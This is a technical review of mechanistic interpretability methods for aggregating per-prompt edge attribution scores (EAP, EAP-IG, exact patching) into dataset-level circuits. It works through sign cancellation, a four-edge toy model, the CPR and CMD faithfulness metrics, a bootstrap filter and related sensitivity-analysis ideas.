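# Combining per-prompt attributions into dataset-level circuit edges: signed averages, magnitudes and variance decomposition

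## From scores on single prompts to one circuit for a dataset

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. Much of their work on language models is about circuits, which are small parts of the network that each reproduce one behaviour of the whole, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To find a circuit, researchers change each connection in turn while the network processes a prompt, measure how much the output changes, and keep the connections that matter.

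Each of these measurements belongs to one prompt, but the circuit has to explain a behaviour across hundreds or thousands of prompts. So every method needs a formula that turns a connection's many scores into one number. The usual choice is a plain average, which works well if the connection does the same job on every prompt. But if the connection makes the right answer more likely on half the prompts and less likely on the other half, its average is close to zero and it is left out of the circuit. Researchers can instead average the absolute values of the scores, divide the variance of the model's output among the connections, or find several circuits instead of one. Choosing between these options requires knowing what a score is and how methods use it to build a circuit.

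### The graph, the prompts and the metric

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It maintains a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) read from this stream and add their outputs back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs transform the vector at one position. Because the outputs are added, each component's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs.

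This additive structure makes it easy to draw the model as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. Every node has an edge to every node downstream, so even GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has 32,491 edges. The graph runs from the input tokens to the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, and a circuit is a subgraph that connects the two.

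Researchers also specify the behaviour precisely, using pairs of prompts and a metric. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The metric $M$ is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. Another much-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), where the prompt names two people and ends as one of them hands something to the other, as in "Mary and John were out shopping, and John passed the milk to". The correct continuation is "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

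Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is narrower than explaining how it produces the right name at all. Good pairs of clean and corrupted prompts are hard to write outside simple templates. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery mostly limited to a few standard tasks. Evidence about how to combine scores therefore comes mostly from short, templated prompts and may not carry over to messier text.

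### Patching one edge

Activation patching measures what an edge does by swapping its value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs of the model: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and a third on the clean prompt in which one internal value comes from the corrupted run and the rest of the computation proceeds as normal. When the target is an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, only $v$ receives the corrupted value, and other nodes that read from $u$ still get the clean one.

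Write $x$ for the clean prompt and $e'$ for the value that edge $e$ carries on its corrupted partner. The exact score of the edge on this prompt is the drop in the metric:

$$s_e(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid e \leftarrow e')$$

A positive score means that the metric falls when the edge loses its clean value, so the edge was raising the metric, and a negative score means that the edge was lowering it. Papers subtract the terms in different orders, so an edge that is positive in one paper can be negative in another. Papers also differ in whether they put corrupted values into a clean run ("noising"), which tests whether a component is necessary, or restore clean values in a corrupted run ("denoising"), which tests whether it is sufficient. The scores here come from noising.

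In the IOI task, several attention heads get negative scores because they reliably push the model away from the right answer. Hanna and colleagues want them in the circuit because they are a significant part of how the model behaves.

Exact patching takes a lot of compute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) count two forward passes for each edge on each prompt. That makes about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, and the model is tiny by current standards. Finer graphs require even more passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-level nodes in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching would need a separate run for each node.

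### Estimating the effect with gradients

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, which replaces the swap with a linear estimate of its effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a circuit-finding algorithm called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The EAP score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

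$$\hat{s}_e(x) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M(x)$$

The difference $z_u - z'_u$ is how much corruption changes the edge's value. The gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ is how steeply the metric responds to a small change in $v$'s input. Their product would equal the effect of patching if the metric were linear between the clean and corrupted values. One backward pass yields the gradients for all edges, so each prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how many edges the model has. A thousand pairs then take 3,000 passes instead of 65 million.

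Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates matched exact patching only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) on a small model that completes Python docstrings. Even so, EAP did better overall than ACDC, an older method that patches and prunes edges one at a time, at recovering circuits that humans had worked out by hand. This suggests that a crude score can still rank roughly the right edges near the top.

The linear estimate fails badly when the metric is flat around the clean value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the gradient is then near zero, and so is the score, however much the edge matters. This happens regularly with attention heads. If a head already puts almost all of its attention on one token, a small change to its input has almost no effect, but swapping the whole input could move the attention to a different token.

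EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, deals with this by measuring the slope at several points. It blends the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of the two prompts in $m$ steps, computes the gradient at each blend, and averages:

$$\hat{s}^{\,\mathrm{IG}}_e(x) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

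Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. If the metric changes between the two prompts, its slope must be nonzero somewhere between them, and the average includes that slope. Five steps were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

In tests on six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. The gap was largest where EAP missed something essential. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underrated the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG's advantage was in getting the most important edges right, though its scores were not consistently closer to the exact scores in absolute terms. It also had the best average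 performance of the methods tested in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Later variants refine the average further. For example, the conductance-based scores in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weight each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step.

### The score table and what happens to it

Running any of these methods on a dataset produces a table with one row per prompt and one column per edge. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the table has about 32 million entries. An aggregation rule is a formula that reduces each column to a single number.

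Each cell already combines several effects, because an edge has a separate effect at every token position and standard methods sum these to get one score per prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) showed in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that an edge with a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another can therefore get a score near zero. They ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI in two ways, once taking absolute values at every position and once summing the signed effects over positions before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. As a control, they repeated the same method on different subsets of the data, and the difference was only 3.9%. Summing can also rank the wrong edges highly, since tiny effects at many positions can add up to more than a big effect at one.

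One could keep the positions separate, but prompts differ in length, and the seventh token in one may have nothing in common with the seventh token in another. Haklay and colleagues address this by labelling spans of text by role, such as "subject", and matching spans across prompts. Most methods instead make one decision per edge for all positions.

Next comes the combination over prompts. Méloux and colleagues describe the standard approach as statistical estimation. It assumes that each edge has a true importance over the whole population of prompts,

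$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[s_e(x)\right],$$

and it estimates this number by the mean of the edge's column. They note that other formulas could take the mean's place.

Once each edge has a single score, the method ranks the edges by signed or absolute value. Mueller and colleagues tie this choice to the purpose of the circuit. Signed ranking favours edges that help, so it suits finding the parts that make the model good at the task. Absolute ranking also includes edges that hurt, so it suits describing everything the model does. Taking the absolute value after averaging cannot undo cancellation, so an edge whose positive and negative scores average to zero still scores zero.

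The last step is to select edges. The top $n$ edges may not form a connected circuit. A node with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input, which is the same as not being in the circuit, and a node with no outgoing edges affects nothing. Hanna and colleagues prune both kinds, and on subject–verb agreement this removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. To limit these losses, they build circuits greedily, starting from the logits. At each step, they consider the unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score, along with its source node. After $n$ steps, they prune any remaining dead ends.

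Hanna and colleagues then test the circuit's faithfulness by running the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If the full model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $m_C$, the normalised faithfulness is $(m_C - b')/(b - b')$. A value of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model. They look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

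### Three things called "variance"

The word "variance" appears all over this literature with different meanings, and they are easy to confuse.

One kind of variance is the spread of an edge's scores across prompts, which is the variance of a single column of the table. It describes the model and the dataset, so if an edge helps on some prompts and hurts on others, collecting more prompts won't make the spread go away. An edge with the same large effect on every prompt has a spread of zero, so a small spread doesn't mean that an edge is unimportant.

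Another measure is the share of the output's variance that an edge accounts for, meaning the fraction of the variance in the model's output that would disappear if the edge's value stopped varying. Sobol indices, a tool from the study of uncertainty in computer models, are one way to compute such shares.

Sampling error is the amount by which an estimate would change if someone drew a new set of prompts. For a mean over $N$ independent prompts, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the edge's scores divided by $N$. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4, the mean has a standard error of 0.4 over 100 prompts and 0.04 over 10,000. Adding prompts reduces the sampling error but not the underlying spread of the scores.

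Published terms don't match these meanings exactly. Wu and colleagues use "resampling variance" for the effect of sampling error on the circuit and "rephrasing variance" for changes in the circuit when the prompts are reworded. Their "sample-wise variance" refers to how one fixed circuit's performance varies from prompt to prompt, not to variation in edge scores.

In one entry to a 2025 competition on finding circuits, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI had both positive and negative scores across 10 samples, as did 6.5% of Qwen-2.5's edges on multiple-choice questions. The entry treats this as a possible sign of noisy scores. If so, filtering out these edges makes sense. But an edge could also change sign because it has opposite effects on different prompts, and filtering it out would then remove part of the mechanism.

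### A model with four edges

A toy model makes the difficulties easier to see. Let four edges carry the numbers $A$, $B$, $C$ and $R$, and let the metric be

$$Y = A + 2BC + 10R$$

On clean prompts, $A$ is always $+1$. $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of each other. $R$ is 1 on one prompt in a hundred, also independently, and 0 on the rest. Corruption changes $A$ from $+1$ to $-1$, flips the signs of $B$ and $C$, and sets $R$ to 0. Patching one edge at a time gives these exact scores:

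| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $BC = +1$, $R = 0$ | 49.5% | +2 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| $BC = -1$, $R = 0$ | 49.5% | +2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| $BC = +1$, $R = 1$ | 0.5% | +2 | +4 | +4 | +10 |
| $BC = -1$, $R = 1$ | 0.5% | +2 | −4 | −4 | +10 |
| Mean over all prompts | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first danger is that positive and negative scores cancel when averaged. Patching $B$ moves the metric by 4 on every prompt, twice as much as patching $A$, yet $B$'s mean score is zero. Better gradients wouldn't help, because $Y$ is linear in each variable separately and plain EAP already computes these scores exactly. The gradient with respect to $B$ is $2C$ and corruption moves $B$ by $2B$, so the product is $4BC$.

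$B$ and $C$ also show that interaction can make summed scores wrong. When both are patched together, the two sign changes cancel, because $(-B)(-C) = BC$. The metric doesn't change, although adding the separate scores predicts a change of 8. No formula applied to the table can detect this, because a model without the interaction can produce the same table. One such model is $Y = A + 2D + 2E + 10R$, where $D$ and $E$ are always equal, are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and flip sign under corruption. Its table is exactly the same, with $D$ and $E$ in place of $B$ and $C$, but patching $D$ and $E$ together does change the metric by 8. Telling the two models apart requires information from outside the table, such as the result of patching both edges at once.

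EAP-IG, by contrast, gives both $B$ and $C$ scores of about zero on every prompt. $C$ changes sign as the input moves from corrupted to clean, so the average gradient with respect to $B$ approaches zero as the number of steps grows. These scores match the effect of patching $B$ and $C$ together, but not the effect of patching either one alone.

Something similar may happen in real models. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, exact edge patching did much worse than EAP-IG on IOI in Qwen-2.5, even though EAP-IG is an approximation of exact patching. They suggest that they may have used too few examples for the exact method, which is slow, and that scoring edges one at a time may not predict well what happens when many edges change together.

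Finally, aggregation can miss an edge that is rarely active. When $R$ is active, it has the largest effect in the model, a drop of 10. Averaged over all prompts, that drop becomes 0.1, a twentieth of $A$'s score, so a circuit with room for only one edge would keep $A$ and lose $R$. A small dataset may also contain no prompts with $R = 1$. For 100 randomly drawn prompts, the chance of this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. $R$'s column is then all zeros, and every aggregation rule will score $R$ as if it did nothing.

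## Averaging the scores with their signs

The simplest aggregation rule averages an edge's scores over all prompts in the dataset, keeping their signs. In the four-edge model, this signed mean is 2 for $A$, 0.1 for $R$, and 0 for $B$ and $C$, whose positive and negative scores cancel. The signed mean can be defended, even though ranking $B$ and $C$ last looks like a failure.

### What the signed mean gets right

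The mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_e(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i \mid e \leftarrow e'_i)$$

The right-hand side is how much corrupting edge $e$ on every prompt would lower average performance. So the signed mean measures an average causal effect, in the same units as the metric. Medical researchers report the same kind of average for a drug that helps some patients and harms others.

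The signed mean is also easy to estimate. If the prompts are a random sample and the scores are exact, it is unbiased, meaning it is right on average at any sample size. Errors in gradient-based scores also average out if they are positive as often as negative, but adding prompts doesn't remove a consistent bias. For example, Syed and colleagues found that EAP overstated the exact effects by about a factor of two on a small docstring model. Computing the mean takes little memory because a program only keeps one running total per edge, about 32,000 numbers for GPT-2 small, instead of the 32 million cells of the full table.

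The best argument for keeping the signs is that an edge with a mean score of zero can be corrupted on every prompt without changing average performance. Someone who wants to know which connections make the model good at a task can therefore reasonably leave that edge out. In the four-edge model, for example, the metric averages 1.1 on clean prompts, and corrupting $B$ on all of them leaves that average at 1.1.

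But when $R$ is inactive, corrupting $B$ changes the metric on every prompt, from 3 to $-1$ if $BC = +1$ and from $-1$ to 3 if $BC = -1$. If a positive metric means a right answer, every right answer among these prompts becomes wrong, every wrong answer becomes right, and accuracy stays the same. The signed mean of zero is correct about average performance but describes what $B$ does very poorly.

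### The signs depend on the comparison

A score's sign only means something relative to a metric and a pair of prompts, and researchers choose both.

The choice of metric can keep scores of opposite sign from cancelling. One of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues use tests for gender bias with prompts like "The nurse said that". The metric is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" for professions stereotyped as female, and the reverse for professions stereotyped as male. The dataset has equal numbers of each. If the metric were always "she" minus "he", an edge that carries the stereotype would raise the metric on half the prompts and lower it on the other half, so the edge's signed mean would be close to zero. Reversing the metric for male-stereotyped professions makes the edge's score positive on all the prompts. This is the easiest remedy for cancellation, but it requires knowing in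 advance which prompts would flip the sign.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) also puts scores from different prompts on a common scale. It pairs prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =", measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the first over its answer to the second, and rescales this preference to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the sign-flipped one. A unit that accounts for half of the gap therefore scores about 0.5 whether the gap is large or small, so it is reasonable to average scores over prompts and compare them between formats.

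The choice of corrupted prompt matters even more. Suppose that, instead of a designed counterpart, the replacement value $e'$ comes from another prompt drawn at random from the same dataset. Write the metric as $f(e, w)$, where $w$ stands for everything else that affects it, including which answer counts as right. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(e, w)] - \mathbb{E}[f(e', w)]$$

If $e$ is independent of $w$, replacing $e$ with an independent draw from the same distribution does not change the joint distribution. Both expectations are therefore equal, so the signed mean is zero however much the edge matters.

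All four edges of the toy model satisfy this condition, so all four signed means are zero. $A$ is always $+1$ on clean prompts, so replacing it has no effect. Replacing $B$ raises the metric as often as it lowers it. Replacing $R$ removes the rare bonus of 10 on about 1% of prompts and adds it on about another 1%. A circuit finder that used random replacements and signed means would find none of these edges.

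Real networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, because the edges and the right answer all depend on the same prompt. In the IOI task, an edge that carries the name "Mary" helps when "Mary" is the right answer. A random replacement would usually carry a different name, so the metric would fall on average. The signed mean then measures how much the metric relies on the match between the edge and the rest of the computation. If the metric is just the edge's contribution plus everything else, the mean is zero again, even if the edge and the rest are correlated. Such edges have a nonzero mean only if the clean prompts have something that the corrupted prompts systematically lack.

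Noising and denoising can also give opposite signs. In the four-edge model, corrupting $B$ in a clean run lowers the metric by $4BC$. In the corrupted run, $B$ and $C$ are both flipped, so their product is unchanged. Restoring $B$ alone flips the sign of the product and changes the metric by $-4BC$. So on the same prompt, $B$ looks helpful under one method and harmful under the other.

The patching direction can also change the whole distribution of scores. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) computed EAP-IG scores in both directions on the same set of prompts. Under denoising, the scores had a long positive tail that reached about 1.2. Under noising, they were roughly symmetric and stayed within about 0.04 of zero. In a signed ranking, some components would clearly stand out at the top under denoising, while helpful and harmful components would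 nearly balance under noising.

### Absolute values before or after averaging

Many papers say that they rank edges by absolute score, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives this as part of the standard recipe. This usually doesn't prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling across prompts, because the averaging comes first. Taking the absolute value after averaging only prevents edges that consistently hurt performance from being ranked low.

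For any edge,

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_e(x_i)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|s_e(x_i)\right|$$

and the two sides are equal only if no two of the edge's scores have opposite signs. Kramár and colleagues turn the gap into a cancellation ratio: one minus the left side divided by the right. It is 0 when all the scores point the same way and 1 when they cancel completely. The last row of this table adds an edge that lowers the metric by 3 on every prompt, much like the attention heads that push against the right answer in IOI.

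| Edge | Signed mean | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| $R$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always harmful | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Syed and colleagues took absolute values before averaging in the original version of EAP, so later methods that average first use a different rule under a similar name. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimate it by averaging absolute values. They do this because positive and negative estimates might otherwise cancel by mistake and hide a component that matters.

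Their definition gives $B$ a contribution of zero, but their estimate for it would be 4. This mismatch does little harm in their setting because they use the estimates only to choose which components to patch exactly. An overestimate leads to some unnecessary patching runs, but an underestimate could permanently exclude a component. They found that effects often cancelled across their IOI prompts, though they didn't measure how many components the other order would have missed.

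### CPR and CMD

After averaging the scores, one still has to decide whether harmful edges belong in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals, sometimes within the same study: finding the parts that make the model perform well, and finding every part that affects its performance. Their benchmark has a separate score for each.

Both scores start from normalised faithfulness. Let $f(k)$ be its value for a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) are

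$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(k)\right|dk$$

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and approximates the areas from these measurements. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

CPR can go well above 1, because a circuit without the harmful edges can outperform the full model. EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.70 on IOI in Gemma-2, so the margin for the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes, was much larger in its circuits than in the full model. When edges were ranked by absolute score, the same method had a CMD of 0.04 on that task, close to a perfect match with the full model.

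Both rankings use scores that are already averaged, so neither recovers an edge whose scores have cancelled. The evaluation may not reveal the loss either. For example, if a circuit contains $A$, $B$ and $R$ but not $C$, corrupting $C$ changes the metric to $A - 2BC + 10R$, which is off by 4 on every prompt. The average is still 1.1, so if faithfulness compares averages, as in Hanna and colleagues' formula, this circuit gets a perfect score of 1. Makou and colleagues warn that aggregate faithfulness can mask failures on individual inputs.

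Another problem with reading CPR and CMD as scores for small circuits is that the integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$. Nine-tenths of the range therefore consists of circuits with more than 10% of the edges, but researchers who want to understand a mechanism usually look for circuits with 1% or 2% of them.

### Filtering out edges with unstable signs

Yaniv Nikankin, Dana Arad and colleagues tried to improve on these rankings in their 2025 competition entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They kept EAP-IG for scoring but changed how they used the scores to choose edges for the circuit.

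They started from the sign instability mentioned earlier, which affected 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI and 6.5% of Qwen-2.5's on multiple-choice questions. These figures exclude edges whose mean score was practically zero.

We can learn little from these figures about how often edges change sign from prompt to prompt, because they compare ten subsets of the data, and each subset's score is already an average. An edge that scores $+5$ on 60% of prompts and $-5$ on the other 40% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 4.9, so over 1,000 prompts its mean has a standard error of about 0.15. Almost every subset of that size would give the edge a positive score, so it would count as stable. The count picks out edges whose mean is small compared with its sampling error, which includes both weak edges and strong ones whose positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

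Nikankin and colleagues made three changes, which they tested separately and in combination.

The first is a bootstrap filter. From a training set of $N$ prompts, they draw ten samples of $N$ prompts with replacement, score every edge on each sample, and compute the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of each edge's ten scores. They keep an edge if the interval $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e/\sqrt{10}$ lies entirely beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side.

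This interval is narrower than an ordinary 95% interval for the edge's score. Each of the ten scores is a mean over $N$ prompts, so $\sigma_e$ already estimates the sampling error. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ gives the uncertainty about the average of the bootstrap runs, which adding runs shrinks towards zero even if the dataset stays the same size. With a threshold of zero, an edge whose true mean is zero would pass somewhat more than half the time, so the filter's strictness depends a good deal on the threshold.

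The second change is a positive–negative ratio (PNR). Ranking by absolute value can fill a circuit with too many harmful edges, so Nikankin and colleagues first reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest by absolute score. The best share differed between models and tasks, and they tuned it for each.

The third replaces greedy selection with integer linear programming (ILP), which finds the connected set of at most $k$ edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, ILP achieved clearly higher total scores than the greedy method but did not significantly improve faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't fully capture the edges' true importance. The same thing would happen if the scores were exact but the edges interacted, because the value of a set of edges would then differ from the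 sum of their scores.

The combinations they chose had mixed success on the public test data. ILP with PNR improved CMD on four of six model–task pairs, but only slightly. The largest improvement was from 0.1846 to 0.1820, and on IOI in Gemma-2, CMD worsened from 0.0658 to 0.0760. ILP with the bootstrap filter improved CPR on four of six pairs, with the largest increase, from 2.27 to 2.51, on IOI in Qwen-2.5.

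Their validation results show the effect of the filter alone, with greedy selection throughout:

| Task and model | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
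| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR went up on all six pairs, but CMD got worse on four, in one case more than tenfold. Not all the CPR gains were robust. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, CPR fell from 1.39 with five bootstrap runs to 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen, which is below the unfiltered score.

The competition's organisers, two of whom also worked on the entry, tested it on private data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, call its CMD scores especially strong. But the published CMD scores are better than plain EAP-IG's on only three model–task pairs, tied on three and worse on three, including Llama-3.1 on multiple choice (0.45 against 0.14). On CPR, the entry beat plain EAP-IG on seven of the nine pairs, but a rival entry that averaged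 several scoring methods beat both on the three pairs it attempted. The organisers found no clear winner across the two metrics.

### Noise or mechanism?

Nikankin and colleagues based the filter on the idea that edges with a consistent sign are more likely to reflect meaningful structure. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may act as a regulariser, suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. But $B$ has a strong, inconsistent effect and is part of how the toy model works.

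The rise in CPR doesn't show whether an edge's sign varies because of noise or because of context. CPR is higher for circuits made of helpful edges, so dropping an edge that might be harmful is likely to raise CPR in either case.

CMD is more informative. If the filter removed only noise, it shouldn't have made the full model harder to match, but it did on four of the six pairs. Some of the discarded edges therefore probably contribute to the model's behavior. A poor mix of positive and negative edges among those that remain must also explain some of the harm. Adding PNR to the filter changes only that mix and restores no discarded edges, yet it lowered CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5 from 0.285 to 0.157, and on multiple choice from 0.326 back to the unfiltered 0.140.

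The plausibility of the noise explanation also depends on how much the prompts differ. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses a stricter filter, discarding every feature that moves in both directions across a set of prompts. Those prompts all express the same fact in different words, so there is less reason to expect a real mechanism to change direction between them. A dataset of multiple-choice questions varies much more. Averaging over it assumes that the model performs the same computation on every example. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual workflow never tests this assumption.

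Makou and colleagues, however, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were, and found no reliable evidence of different computations. The circuits contained different edges, but edges specific to one frequency band also worked on the others. This shows that the edges in a circuit can change between samples without any change in mechanism. It doesn't show that sign changes are harmless, because the experiment concerned which edges a search keeps, not the sign of an edge's effect.

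Researchers could check the unstable edges with exact patching, which has no measurement noise on a given pair of prompts because the network computes the same result every time. If an edge's exact scores all have the same sign and only its gradient estimates change sign, the changes are approximation error. For GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges is at most about 3,000, and patching them on 100 prompts would take about a hundredth of the compute needed to patch every edge on 1,000 prompts.

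If the exact scores do change sign, the next step is to look for a property of the prompt that predicts the sign, and to test the prediction on new prompts. In the toy model, whether $B$ and $C$ agree always predicts the sign of $B$'s score. An edge like that should stay in the circuit, with a note of when it helps and when it hurts.

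## Averaging the size of the effect

An edge can have a large effect on a model's output without improving it on average. If an edge's importance is how far it moves the metric in either direction, then $B$ in the four-edge model is twice as important as $A$. Kramár and colleagues (2024) used the size of an effect as their measure of causal importance, though they acknowledged that its sign may be interesting.

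### Absolute values and squares

The simplest ways to average sizes are the mean absolute score and the mean square:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_e(x_i)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_e(x_i)^2$$

Positive and negative scores can't cancel under either rule, and each still needs only one running total per edge. The four-edge model gives these values:

| Edge | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Mean square | Variance across prompts |
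|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| $C$ | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| $R$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Both rules move $B$ and $C$ from the bottom of the ranking to the top. They differ on $R$, the edge active on one prompt in a hundred. $R$'s mean absolute score is a twentieth of $A$'s, but its mean square is a quarter of $A$'s, because squaring gives large scores more weight. Higher powers would raise $R$ further.

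The variance across prompts also picks out $B$ and $C$, so it may look like a third option. But variance measures how far scores lie from their own mean, not from zero, and the two are related by

$$\text{mean square} = (\text{signed mean})^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Ranking by variance therefore ignores the part of the effect that is the same on every prompt. $A$ has the same effect on every prompt, so it would rank last, behind $R$.

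Averaging sizes also helps when the replacement values come from random prompts, a case where all four signed means were zero. A random replacement for $B$ differs from the original half the time and then moves the metric by 4, so $B$'s mean absolute score is 2, compared with about 0.2 for $R$. $A$ still scores zero because its replacement is always identical to the original.

The drawback of absolute values is that they also stop errors from cancelling. Suppose an edge is idle, meaning it has no effect, but its gradient estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its signed mean approaches zero as the dataset grows, but its mean absolute score approaches 0.4, four times the score of $R$. A model with thousands of idle edges could easily have many that outrank $R$. The mean square ranks the two edges correctly in this example, giving 0.25 for the idle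 edge and 1 for $R$. Exact patching avoids the problem because it gives an idle edge a score of exactly zero.

### Cancellation inside a single prompt

Effects can also cancel before anyone averages over prompts. Haklay and colleagues found cancellation between token positions, and Kramár and colleagues found it between paths through the network.

A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read what it wrote. Suppose the direct effect is $+10$ and the indirect effect is $-9.5$, for a total of 0.5. If a gradient method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, it gets $-9.975$. Because the two effects nearly cancel, this small error reduces the total to 0.025, a twentieth of the true value, and the component looks unimportant.

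Their remedy, GradDrop, recomputes the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, which takes one backward pass per layer. This disrupts the cancellation whenever the indirect effect runs through the blocked layer. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates. In one test on a 12-billion-parameter model, two of the three worst misses it corrected had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

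Taking absolute values at such a fine level isn't always an improvement. If the effects of two paths really cancel, patching the component has little effect, and the sum of their sizes overstates it. Exact patching can correct this afterwards, but without it the estimate would be a bad final score.

### Morris's elementary effects

People who build computer models of physical systems encountered sign cancellation well before interpretability researchers did. Their field, uncertainty quantification, studies how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. A climate or chemistry model may have dozens of inputs and take minutes to run, so its users first want to know which inputs they can ignore.

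Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed changing one input at a time from many random starting points. With the inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the elementary effect of input $i$ at a point $x$ is

$$d_i(x) = \frac{y(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \Delta, \ldots, x_k) - y(x)}{\Delta},$$

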